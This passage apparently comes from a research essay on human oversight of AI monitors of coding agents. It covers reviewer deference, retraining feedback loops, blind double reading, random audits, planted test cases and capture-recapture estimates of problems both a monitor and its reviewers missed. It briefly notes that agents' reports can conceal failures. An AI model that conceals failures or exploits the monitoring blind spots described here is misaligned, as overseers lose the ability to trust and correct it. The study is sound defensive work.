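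The participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them about equally. Reviewers' own reports are therefore a poor way to tell whether a monitor has changed their judgement.

These experiments come closest to showing the whole loop, but they complete only one turn of it. Each stage used new people, and Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the third group's answers. They also don't know how long the learned bias lasts. Brief glimpses of faces and dots leave people unusually uncertain, so an experienced reviewer with time to examine the evidence might pick up less bias from a monitor's mistakes.

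Even so, the results cast doubt on the recursion's assumption that reviewers' unaided judgement stays fixed. Suppose that, with d = 0.5, each round also moved the reviewers' own miss rate a tenth of the way towards the monitor's. The two rates would then meet at about 18.3% instead of 20%, leaving the reviewers slightly better than they started and the monitor much worse. A monitor that magnified the reviewers' bias, as the network did, could leave both worse than they started.

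### The missing field study

No published field study appears to have followed both a monitor and its reviewers through several retrainings. Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works on people and AI adapting to each other, and in 23 of them neither side adapted. Only seven described adaptation on both sides, and only 11 observed more than one episode of work. Moghaddam and Alipour conclude that "almost nothing scores the loop", meaning that hardly anyone measures whether repeated adaptation improves the combined result. Their review aimed to cover the range of methods rather than every study, so it could have missed a field study of this kind.

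*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for classifying messages that is designed so that the person and the model learn from each other. Most organisations, by contrast, retrain a monitor without checking what its reviewers have learned from it.

The best field evidence of people and an algorithm influencing each other comes from house prices. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, studied Zestimate, the automated price estimate on the American property website Zillow. They used changes to the algorithm to isolate its influence. Asking and selling prices responded to the estimate, and the estimate changed quickly after someone listed or sold a house. But in their simulations, a disturbance to prices soon faded.

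An earlier analysis by Malik, which Adam and colleagues cite, found that Zestimate amplified pricing errors, particularly when it overestimated a price. The two results are compatible if an error grows at first and later dies out. Neither result establishes what happens with a monitor, because reviewers' verdicts aren't tested against what a buyer will pay, as house prices are.

In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied a system closer to a monitor. The system, CHARTwatch, warns staff at a Toronto hospital when a patient may be about to deteriorate. They asked clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked what happened next. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed with an alert was associated with what they then did for the patient.

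The researchers used these observations to choose realistic settings for simulating repeated retraining. Each retraining reduced the model's AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. This suggests that a model in a real hospital could degrade much more slowly than in the worst-case simulations, and that the damage from any single update could be easy to overlook. The study measured clinicians' responses during one period and simulated the rest, so it could not show whether their judgement changed as the model did.

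Moghaddam and Alipour recommend studies that follow the same partners over repeated episodes and compare their joint performance each time with that of the better partner working alone. To study a monitor and its reviewers, researchers would also have to test both on the same known problems after every retraining, without letting either see the other's verdicts. Otherwise, they could measure how often the pair failed but not whether the two had begun to fail on the same cases.

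## Having reviewers judge before they see the monitor's verdict

To find out whether a monitor and its reviewers miss the same problems, an organisation needs to know what the reviewers thought before the monitor influenced them. It can ask each reviewer for a verdict before showing them the monitor's, then let them revise it. It can have two people judge each case separately and a third settle their disagreements. Or it can hide the monitor's verdict from reviewers, which protects their judgement most but gives them the least help from the monitor.

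### A first verdict that stays on record

In the simplest design, the reviewer examines the case and records a verdict. The software then shows the monitor's verdict, and the reviewer can change their own. The organisation keeps both of the reviewer's verdicts, and the difference between them shows how much the monitor influenced the reviewer.

Forensic scientists call a similar procedure sequential unmasking. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's fingerprint may start to find its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, therefore wants examiners to document the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. In one version, examiners must also state how confident they are, and they can make only limited changes to their first description afterwards.

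*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version in which the expert sees all the information in order, starting with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A reviewer of a coding agent would first see the proposed command and the files it affects, then the agent's explanation, and finally the monitor's score.

Reviewers spend more time on every case with this design, and they have to make their first search without the monitor's help. The organisation also has to choose between the reviewer's first and final verdicts when it retrains the monitor. The final verdict may be more accurate, but it can contain the monitor's errors. The first contains only the reviewer's errors, and training can average out the random ones. If nobody is available to settle disagreements, the first verdict is therefore the safer label, even when the organisation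 acts on the final one.

### Whether judging first improves the decision

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested judging first as one of three cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they accept an answer. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing functions, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button, depending on the function, before they saw the suggestion and explanation.

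| Participants who found the right ingredient | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. Overall scores barely changed, so people probably used the AI less when it was right. The averages imply that on questions where the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing function and 72% without one.

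The three forcing functions did not differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short delay. Participants found these designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that picks the design its reviewers prefer might choose badly.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no benefit from judging first. They asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half listened, gave a verdict and their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

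The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then made its recommendations less reliable in steps, from 90% correct in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The judge-first group scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's recommendation first. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

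This is good evidence that judging first doesn't reliably protect the final decision, but weak evidence that it does harm. The two groups' scores changed differently across the four blocks, and the difference was larger than chance would usually produce. But each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the last block's in almost one study in ten. The AI also failed more quickly and completely than most real systems would, and participants had little other information about the patients.

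### Why the first verdict gives way

As the AI deteriorated, the judge-first group's final verdicts became less accurate but their first, unaided verdicts did not, so participants must have abandoned some correct answers. Their confidence in their first verdicts also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system doubted themselves instead of the system.

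The effect of revising a judgment after seeing the monitor's verdict depends on how accurate the monitor is. Suppose a reviewer judges 80% of cases correctly unaided, makes errors independently of the monitor, and adopts the monitor's verdict in half of their disagreements.

| Monitor's accuracy | Wrong first verdicts corrected | Right first verdicts abandoned | Reviewer's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
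| 90% | 9% of cases | 4% of cases | 85% |
| 50% | 5% of cases | 20% of cases | 65% |

A reviewer's willingness to listen to the monitor helps when the monitor is good but does serious damage when it is failing. Reviewers can't decide how much to listen without knowing which is the case, and few of the physicians noticed the change.

Making reviewers more stubborn wouldn't solve the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. If the reviewers in the example never revised their verdicts, they would stay at 80% with either monitor and gain nothing from the better one.

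A reviewer's first verdict may also be less independent than it looks. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people picked up a network's bias from earlier cases and showed it before they saw its next answer. Reviewers might also rush their first verdict because they know the monitor's is coming. Scoring first verdicts separately would give reviewers a reason to take them seriously.

A reviewer's first verdict can help the operator notice that the monitor is failing, even when it doesn't improve the decision. If reviewers' first verdicts were 75% accurate and their errors were independent of the monitor's, they would agree with a 90% accurate monitor in 70% of cases. If the monitor started getting every case wrong, they would agree in only 25%. The operator could see that drop in the stored first verdicts, even if every reviewer still trusted the monitor. Final verdicts would give a weaker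 signal, because reviewers would already have changed some of them to match the monitor's.

### Two blind readers and an arbiter

European guidelines recommend that two readers examine every mammogram in breast screening. The reading is blind if the second reader can't see the first reader's decision. In England, another reader or a group arbitrates when the two disagree about whether to recall a woman for more tests.

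*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers agreed 67% of the time if they could see that decision and 61% if they couldn't. But when the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made almost no difference. Among women at their first screening, for example, the estimated chance that the second reader would recall them was about 2.3% either way.

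In these records, open reading therefore led second readers to copy the first reader's flags, but it did not make them more likely to overlook what the first reader had passed. A copied recall can still cause harm because it bypasses an arbiter who might have dismissed it. After arbitration, 3.96% of women were recalled with blind reading, compared with 4.16% with open reading. A slightly larger share of the women recalled with blind reading had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%), and the number of cancers found per woman screened was about the same.

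Some of these differences probably had other causes, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though they had no earlier decision to copy in either case. A monitor's silence may also have more influence than a colleague's, because these second readers had to record a decision on every mammogram, whereas many reviewers of AI monitors mainly see flagged cases.

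The benefit of blind reading also depends on what happens after a disagreement. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of screening without arbitration, in which blind double reading detected 83% of cancers and open double reading 76%, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The either-flag rule similarly produces more catches and more false alarms when applied to a monitor and a reviewer.

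Letting the second reader choose whether to see the first verdict weakens the design. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied a Scottish service whose software hid the first reader's opinion unless the second reader chose to reveal it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. The records didn't show who had looked, and higher agreement wasn't clearly linked to the number of cancers found. But the study didn't include cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, so it could have missed some of the harm. If second readers can see the first verdict, having the less experienced person read first should reduce this deference.

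A second reader adds a lot of work for each extra cancer found. In another Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding one raised the number of cancers detected from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. At these rates, 1,250 extra readings found one more cancer and led to seven or eight more recalls.

A monitor can take the place of one of the two readers. Suppose it misses 10% of real problems, the reviewer misses 20% unaided, and their misses are independent. Of every 100 problems, both catch 72, they disagree about 26, and both miss 2. If an arbiter wrongly dismisses a tenth of the disputed problems, fewer than 5 of the 100 are mislabelled, compared with 20 with the reviewer's first verdict alone.

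The arbitrated verdict is therefore usually the best training label in this design, provided the arbiter doesn't know which verdict came from the monitor. An arbiter who knows may defer to the monitor like any other reviewer. The organisation should still store the original verdicts to measure how often the reviewer and the monitor make the same mistakes. Arbitration can't catch the two problems that both missed, so the labels will still make the monitor look slightly better than it is.

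The arbiter's workload depends mainly on false alarms. If 1% of cases contain a problem, and the monitor and the reviewer each independently flag 5% of harmless cases, they will disagree on about 970 of every 10,000 cases, and only 26 of those will contain a problem.

### When AI decides how many people look

The Swedish MASAI trial found more cancers with fewer human readings, which seems to contradict the case for independent readers. Its AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That makes an average of about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, which explains nearly all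 of the trial's 44% reduction in reading work.

The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so they did not read the mammograms independently of it. Even so, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

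MASAI shows that a radiologist with a good AI can do better than two radiologists without one. It doesn't show whether those radiologists would have done better still by reading each mammogram before they saw the AI's marks, because no group did so. The trial also covered only one round of screening and didn't measure the effect of retraining the AI on its readers' decisions. If a hospital retrained its AI this way, most of the labels would each come from a single radiologist who had seen the AI's marks. Cancers diagnosed later would correct some of those labels, a check that many other monitors lack.

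In other screening studies, radiologists have made their initial readings without seeing the AI's results. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to ordinary double reading of 15,356 German mammograms. The radiologists saw its results only at a consensus meeting held to discuss every case that a radiologist or the AI had flagged.

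| Method | Cancers found | Cases discussed | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

Only the AI flagged 10 of the 115 cancers, and it missed 13 that the radiologists flagged. The AI and the radiologists also tended to miss different kinds of cancer. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were all of a less aggressive type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that screening still needs human readers.

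The study can't give a coincident-failure ratio, because nobody yet knew which cancers all three readers had missed. Those cancers would be found only when the women fell ill or returned for their next screening. These figures would imply only one or two of them if the AI's misses were independent of the radiologists', but there could be many more if both had trouble with the same cancers.

A monitor can contribute as a separate reader without showing its verdict to the human reviewer. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, one radiologist and an AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives a plausible range from no difference to 9% more.

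### A reviewer who never sees the monitor's verdict

In the strictest design, the reviewer gives one verdict and never learns the monitor's. Software then combines the two, for example by stopping a case if either flags it. The reviewer can't defer to the monitor on that case, so their verdict can be used directly as an unaided training label. But they also can't use the monitor's warning to look again at something they overlooked.

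Forensic laboratories have similar arrangements. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018), the summary of a research project on handwriting and bloodstain analysis, describes a case manager who knows the whole case but gives the examiner only what the task requires. Another option is blind re-examination, where a second examiner repeats the important judgements without the information that might have biased the first.

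Reviewers can sometimes infer the monitor's verdict even when it is not shown on the screen. If they receive only flagged cases, they know the verdict as soon as a case arrives. The order of cases can also reveal it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

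Stewart and Kukucka also asked 149 people to compare a suspect's face with three candidates, each shown with a randomly assigned confidence score. On average, participants rated the candidate with the highest score 4.2 out of 7 for similarity and the one with the lowest score 3.2. But they chose each of the three as the culprit about equally often. A score can therefore change how someone sees the evidence without changing their final choice, although these participants were not trained examiners.

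To conceal the monitor's verdict, an organisation has to mix unflagged cases into the review queue in random order. In the earlier example, the monitor flags about 585 of every 10,000 cases, and 90 of those contain a real problem. Adding an equal number of unflagged cases would double the reviewers' work and halve the share of problems in the queue, from about 15% to 8%. Reviewers would still have some reason to suspect any given case, but they could no longer assume the monitor had flagged it.

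Reviewers may be unable to judge every case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. That would make better use of their time, but they would miss errors where nobody expected the AI to be weak.

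### Raw evidence instead of a summary

A reviewer can't judge independently if everything they know about a case comes from the system they are checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures. Reviewers who see the commands and changed files can notice when these differ from the agent's account.

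The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues offers some support for this approach, since people coped better with the AI's mistakes when they saw its evidence without its verdict. But the AI had chosen that evidence, and a monitor that overlooks a destructive command is unlikely to include it in the extract it prepares for the reviewer. Reviewers therefore also need a way to open the full record.

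People with access to the full evidence may not rely on it. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked, but they still accepted many wrong recommendations. For long tasks, the full record may also be too long for anyone to read, so the reviewer may end up either relying on a summary that could mislead them or skimming the log.

### Regular unaided work and rotation

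Reviewers who regularly work without the monitor may be less likely to lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues urge organisations to preserve their overseers' knowledge of the work, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring physicians to make their own judgement first might help them keep their diagnostic ability. Neither paper tested this. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI, but it did not compare doctors who had practised unaided with doctors who hadn't.

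Ordinary cases may also provide too little practice at finding rare problems. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 cases a day and judges 20 of them without the monitor. If 1% of cases contain a problem, the reviewer will judge a problem case unaided only about once every five working days. To get more practice, the reviewer would need a collection of known examples and feedback on each answer.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. The decline Anthropic measured over long sessions makes this plausible, but that study didn't test whether a break or a change of task would restore attention. Rotation over weeks or months might also bring in people who have not yet started to judge cases the way a particular monitor does.

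A drawback of rotating reviewers is that newcomers may defer more. The less experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied more on the AI's estimates, and the Scottish second readers agreed more with senior colleagues. An organisation could therefore have newcomers judge without seeing the monitor's verdict, and compare their answers with those of experienced reviewers who also work unaided.

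## Random audits, planted test cases and separate training labels

Reviewers who judge before seeing the monitor's verdict can still miss the same problems as the monitor, and their records won't show it. To find those problems, the organisation needs an audit sample, which it draws at random from both flagged and unflagged cases and gives to people who can't see the monitor's verdict.

### Who judges the sample

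Auditors should come from outside the review team, because people who have worked with a monitor for months may have come to judge cases the way it does. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses made with an AI tool. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases and may have the system retrained. Audit samples are mainly useful for systemic oversight.

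An auditor checking a coding agent would see the proposed command, the user's request and the affected files, but not the monitor's score or the reviewer's decision. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged cases so that the auditor can't infer the monitor's verdict from a case's selection. Flagged cases also need auditing because reviewers sometimes clear a real problem or confirm a false alarm.

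Engineers can then compare the verdicts of the auditors, the monitor and the reviewer on each case. They take the problems the auditors found and count how many the monitor missed, how many the reviewer missed and how many both missed. They use these counts to calculate the coincident-failure ratio.

Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers override the monitor with how often the monitor is wrong. In the earlier example, about 85% of flags were false alarms, so reviewers who overturned only 20% of flags would be confirming most of the monitor's mistakes.

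Ghanem goes further and predicts that, at high volumes, auditing a sample of reversible actions will catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. Nobody has tested this directly. An audit of 1% of cases can by itself catch at most about 1% of the errors the monitor misses, so most of the benefit would have to come from using the results to improve the monitor. Audits also happen after the action has run, so Ghanem limits the proposal to reversible actions.

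### How many audits rare errors require

If a share p of cases contain a problem, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. Auditors who find no problems in n cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 0.1% of cases contain a problem, they need to check about 3,000 cases and find no problems.

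A limit of 0.1% isn't strict when problems are rare. In the earlier example, 1% of all cases contained a problem and the monitor missed 10% of those problems, but that left only one problem in about 940 unflagged cases, a rate just above 0.1%.

The estimate is also imprecise when auditors do find something. If they found three problems in 3,000 unflagged cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.29%, so the monitor's miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 23%.

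Detecting a loss of independence takes even more audits. Suppose again that the monitor misses 10% of problems, the reviewer misses 20% unaided, and a flag from either one stops a case. If the reviewer never defers to the monitor, 2 in every 10,000 cases are problems that escape. If the reviewer defers on 90% of cases, that number rises to about 9. An audit of 3,000 random cases would find no escapes 55% of the time with a reviewer who never defers, and 6% of the time with one who defers on 90% of cases. A single audit that finds no escapes is therefore only moderate evidence that reviewers are still checking. Over five such audits, the expected numbers of escapes would be 3 and 14, which are much easier to tell apart.

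These calculations assume that auditors make no mistakes. If they overlook a fifth of problems, a clean audit of 3,000 cases supports a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. False alarms distort the results more. Auditors who wrongly objected to 0.5% of harmless cases would report about 15 false problems in 3,000 unflagged cases, alongside three real ones. A second auditor should judge every reported problem without knowing the first one's verdict. Since auditors are also searching for something rare, the organisation can slip known problems into their queue to measure how many they miss.

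### Sampling more where the risk is higher

An organisation can get a better estimate from the same number of audits by auditing a larger share of the risky cases. Suppose 100,000 unflagged cases contain 100 problems, and 80 of those are among the 10,000 cases in which an agent did something hard to undo. The organisation audits 1,500 of those 10,000 cases and 1,500 of the other 90,000.

| Group | Cases | Problems | Audits | Problems found, on average | Cases each audit represents |
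|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo | 10,000 | 80 | 1,500 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 0.3 | 60 |

Without reweighting, the estimated problem rate would be about 0.4%, four times the true rate, because risky cases are overrepresented in the sample. Reweighting counts each problem found among the risky cases as 6.7 problems and each one found elsewhere as 60, which brings the estimated total to the correct 100 on average. The estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 5,800 cases, so the organisation saves nearly half of the work.

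The saving depends on knowing where the problems are. If the auditors found nothing in the larger group, the 3/n rule would still allow a rate of 0.2% there, or 180 problems. If they had instead found nothing in a simple random sample of 3,000, the rule would have limited the total to about 100. Sampling by risk therefore gives a better estimate when the organisation is right about where the risk is, but a weaker guarantee when it may be wrong.

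Grouping cases by the monitor's own score works poorly if the organisation is most worried about the monitor's confident mistakes, because those all fall in the low-risk group. However the cases are grouped, every case needs some chance of selection. Reweighting cannot make up for a group that nobody samples, as the policing correction also showed.

### Planted bombs in airport baggage

Random audits find few problems because few exist. An organisation can test how well reviewers detect problems by slipping planted cases, which contain a known problem, unannounced into their ordinary work. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, software that inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag.

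Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

1. The software adds a stored image of a weapon to between 1% and 4% of bags, at a random position.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether the item was planted.
3. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image, in case it also contains a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

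Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that the software also shows a message when a screener misses a planted item. Screeners would otherwise almost never learn that they had missed something. The planted images also make weapons appear more often, which should counteract the tendency to overlook rare targets.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. The images vary in difficulty, so a screener might score well by getting an easy set. After about 100 images, at least 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth. By the formula they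 tested, raising that share to 80% would take about 170 images, and raising it to 90% would take about 390. They recommend at least 80%, and ideally more than 90%, when a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day, 3% of them planted, would see 100 planted cases in about 17 working days and 390 in about 13 weeks. A change in one reviewer's performance could therefore take months to show up reliably, although a change in a whole team's average would show up sooner.

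The scores also predicted how screeners performed in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Earlier evidence was weaker. Buser and colleagues cite a study that found a modest correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

### When planted cases look planted

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their airport. They oversampled images that screeners had missed, then corrected the results for this, much like the reweighting above. Screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

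Screeners at this airport detected 88% of planted images, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think they would probably detect a smaller share of real weapons, because some of the planted images were unrealistic and easier to spot. If screeners caught 98% of the unrealistic images, they would have caught only about 83% of the realistic ones, missing 17% of those instead of 12%. The scores can still rank screeners fairly well, because everyone gets a mixture of easy and hard images.

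When weapons were added to loose items in a tray, 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when they were added to bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often but keeping some trays so that screeners don't stop looking at them. Similarly, if reviewers of an AI monitor learned that planted cases always involved deleted files, they might watch for deletions and neglect payments.

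If an organisation builds its planted cases from problems its reviewers have already caught, it will test the reviewers only on problems they can already spot. Problems that auditors or customers discovered make better tests, because both the monitor and a reviewer missed them. Ghanem also recommends keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly, so that an attacker can't prepare for them. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least a tenth of its images each year.

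### Measuring deference with planted cases

A reviewer who misses more problems when the monitor has also missed them may be deferring to it, but those problems may also be harder for both to spot. Planted cases allow a more reliable test. The organisation can show the same planted problem to a group of reviewers and choose at random which of them see it flagged. Because both groups see the same problem, a difference in their miss rates can only come from the monitor's apparent verdict.

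In the simple model, suppose a reviewer misses 20% of problems when working alone and defers to the monitor on 90% of cases. That reviewer would miss 2% of planted problems with a flag and 92% of those without one. The 90-point difference equals the deference rate. A reviewer who judged every case independently would miss 20% of both groups.

In this test, the organisation shows reviewers a false verdict, so they should know in advance that this sometimes happens. Knowing this may make them check more carefully, which would be welcome, but the test would then measure less deference than there was before it began. The planted problem must be unable to do harm whatever the reviewer decides. In Anthropic's study, for example, the dangerous commands never ran.

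### Why two judges' overlap can hide what both missed

It might seem possible to estimate joint misses without any audits, by looking at how much the monitor's and reviewer's catches overlap. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then see how many in a second catch carry a mark. If half of the second catch is marked, they infer that they marked about half of the population. For two judges, the formula is

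estimated problems = (caught by A × caught by B) ÷ caught by both

In Anthropic's study, people caught 143 dangerous commands and the classifier caught 937, including 137 that people also caught. The formula gives a total of 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978, but the true total was 1,053. People and the classifier together caught 943 commands, so the estimate implies that about 35 got past both, when 110 actually did.

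The error arises because the formula assumes that the classifier and people catch commands independently. The classifier had blocked 96% of the commands that people caught, so the formula uses 96% as the classifier's catch rate on all commands. The real rate was 89%. The estimate was too high because people mostly caught commands that were also easier for the classifier to catch.

These judges worked separately. The estimate gets much worse when one judge defers to the other. The table shows what happens with 1,000 problems when the monitor misses 10%, the unaided reviewer misses 20%, and their unaided misses are independent.

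| Deference rate | Caught by monitor | Caught by reviewer | Caught by both | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 800 | 720 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 850 | 810 | 4 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 890 | 882 | 0.2 | 92 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 100 |

The formula is exact when the reviewer never defers. At a deference rate of 0.9, it implies that almost no problems remain undetected, although 9.2% have escaped. The reviewer's copied catches increase the overlap between the two judges' catches, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate of what they missed. A problem that both judges missed looks the same in the records as a harmless case, so finding it requires judging the case itself again.

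### Audited labels and the next monitor

Audits can also improve the labels that train the monitor. Let a be the share of training labels that come from auditors, and g the auditors' miss rate. The earlier recursion then becomes

m(next) = a × g + (1 − a) × [d × m + (1 − d) × r]

Retraining stops changing the monitor when m(next) equals m, which happens at

m = [a × g + (1 − a)(1 − d) × r] ÷ [1 − (1 − a) × d]

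The table gives this long-run miss rate for auditors who miss 2% of problems and reviewers who miss 20% unaided.

| Share of labels from auditors | Monitor's long-run miss rate (d = 0.5) | Monitor's long-run miss rate (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 19.6% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 9.7% | 4.3% |

Audits help more when reviewers defer more. A label that repeats the monitor's verdict doesn't shift the monitor's later verdicts, so only the other labels determine what it ends up learning. With 10% of cases audited and d = 0.5, every 100 labels include 10 from auditors, 45 from reviewers' own judgement and 45 copies. Auditors therefore supply 10 of the 55 labels that can change the monitor. At d = 0.9, reviewers contribute only 9 judgements of their own, so auditors supply 10 of 19.

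Deference still does harm, though. Suppose reviewers always miss the same fifth of problems, and a flag from either the monitor or the reviewer stops a case. With 10% of labels audited, the share of problems that escape would rise over repeated retraining from 6% to 16.6% at d = 0.5, and from 9.2% to 10.4% at d = 0.9. Both final rates are better than the 20% that would escape without audits, but neither restores the original level of protection.

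Correcting a monitor's errors through training takes far more audits than measuring them. For an organisation with a million cases, 3,000 audits are enough for a useful estimate but make up only 0.3% of the labels, too few to change the monitor much. Engineers can give audited labels more weight in training. If these labels make up 10% of the total, counting each one six times raises their effective share to 40%, but it also magnifies the auditors' own mistakes.

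If the monitor learns the majority verdict instead of reproducing the mix of labels, a few audited labels may have no effect on a blind spot that every reviewer shares. Engineers would then have to use the audits to find the kind of case that reviewers misjudge, and correct or remove the older labels on those cases.

### Recording where each label came from

Engineers can weight labels differently only if they know how people produced each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable record that runs from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the feedback. For labels used to train a monitor, the most important entry is whether the reviewer had seen the monitor's verdict before labeling.

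| Origin of the label | Use in training | Use in testing the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Blind audit | Yes, with extra weight | Yes, if kept out of training |
| Reviewer's verdict before seeing the monitor's | Yes | Only as a supplement, because it contains the reviewer's blind spots |
| Reviewer's verdict after seeing the monitor's | With less weight | No |
| No review, assumed harmless | Preferably not | No |

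Each record should also include the monitor's version and, for audited cases, the probability that the case would be selected, which is needed to reweight the sample later. Planted cases need their own tag. If 3% of a reviewer's cases are planted and 1% of the rest contain a real problem, about three-quarters of the problems the reviewer sees are artificial. A monitor trained on all the reviewer's cases might learn to recognise planted ones and greatly overestimate how often problems occur.

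### Untouched test cases and an old monitor

Some audited cases should never enter training, so that engineers can test each new monitor on labels it hasn't learned from. Ghanem recommends that an independent party run this test whenever engineers retrain a detection model, and that a named person responsible for the system approve the change.

A random test set contains few problems. Of 3,000 random cases, about 30 would contain one, and if engineers used half of those for training, 15 would remain for testing. If the monitor missed 2 of the 15, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Organisations therefore need to collect test problems over a long period, or draw more from high-risk cases and reweight the results. They also need to replace old test cases, because engineers who repeatedly pick the version that scores best on the same set will gradually favour monitors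 that suit those cases.

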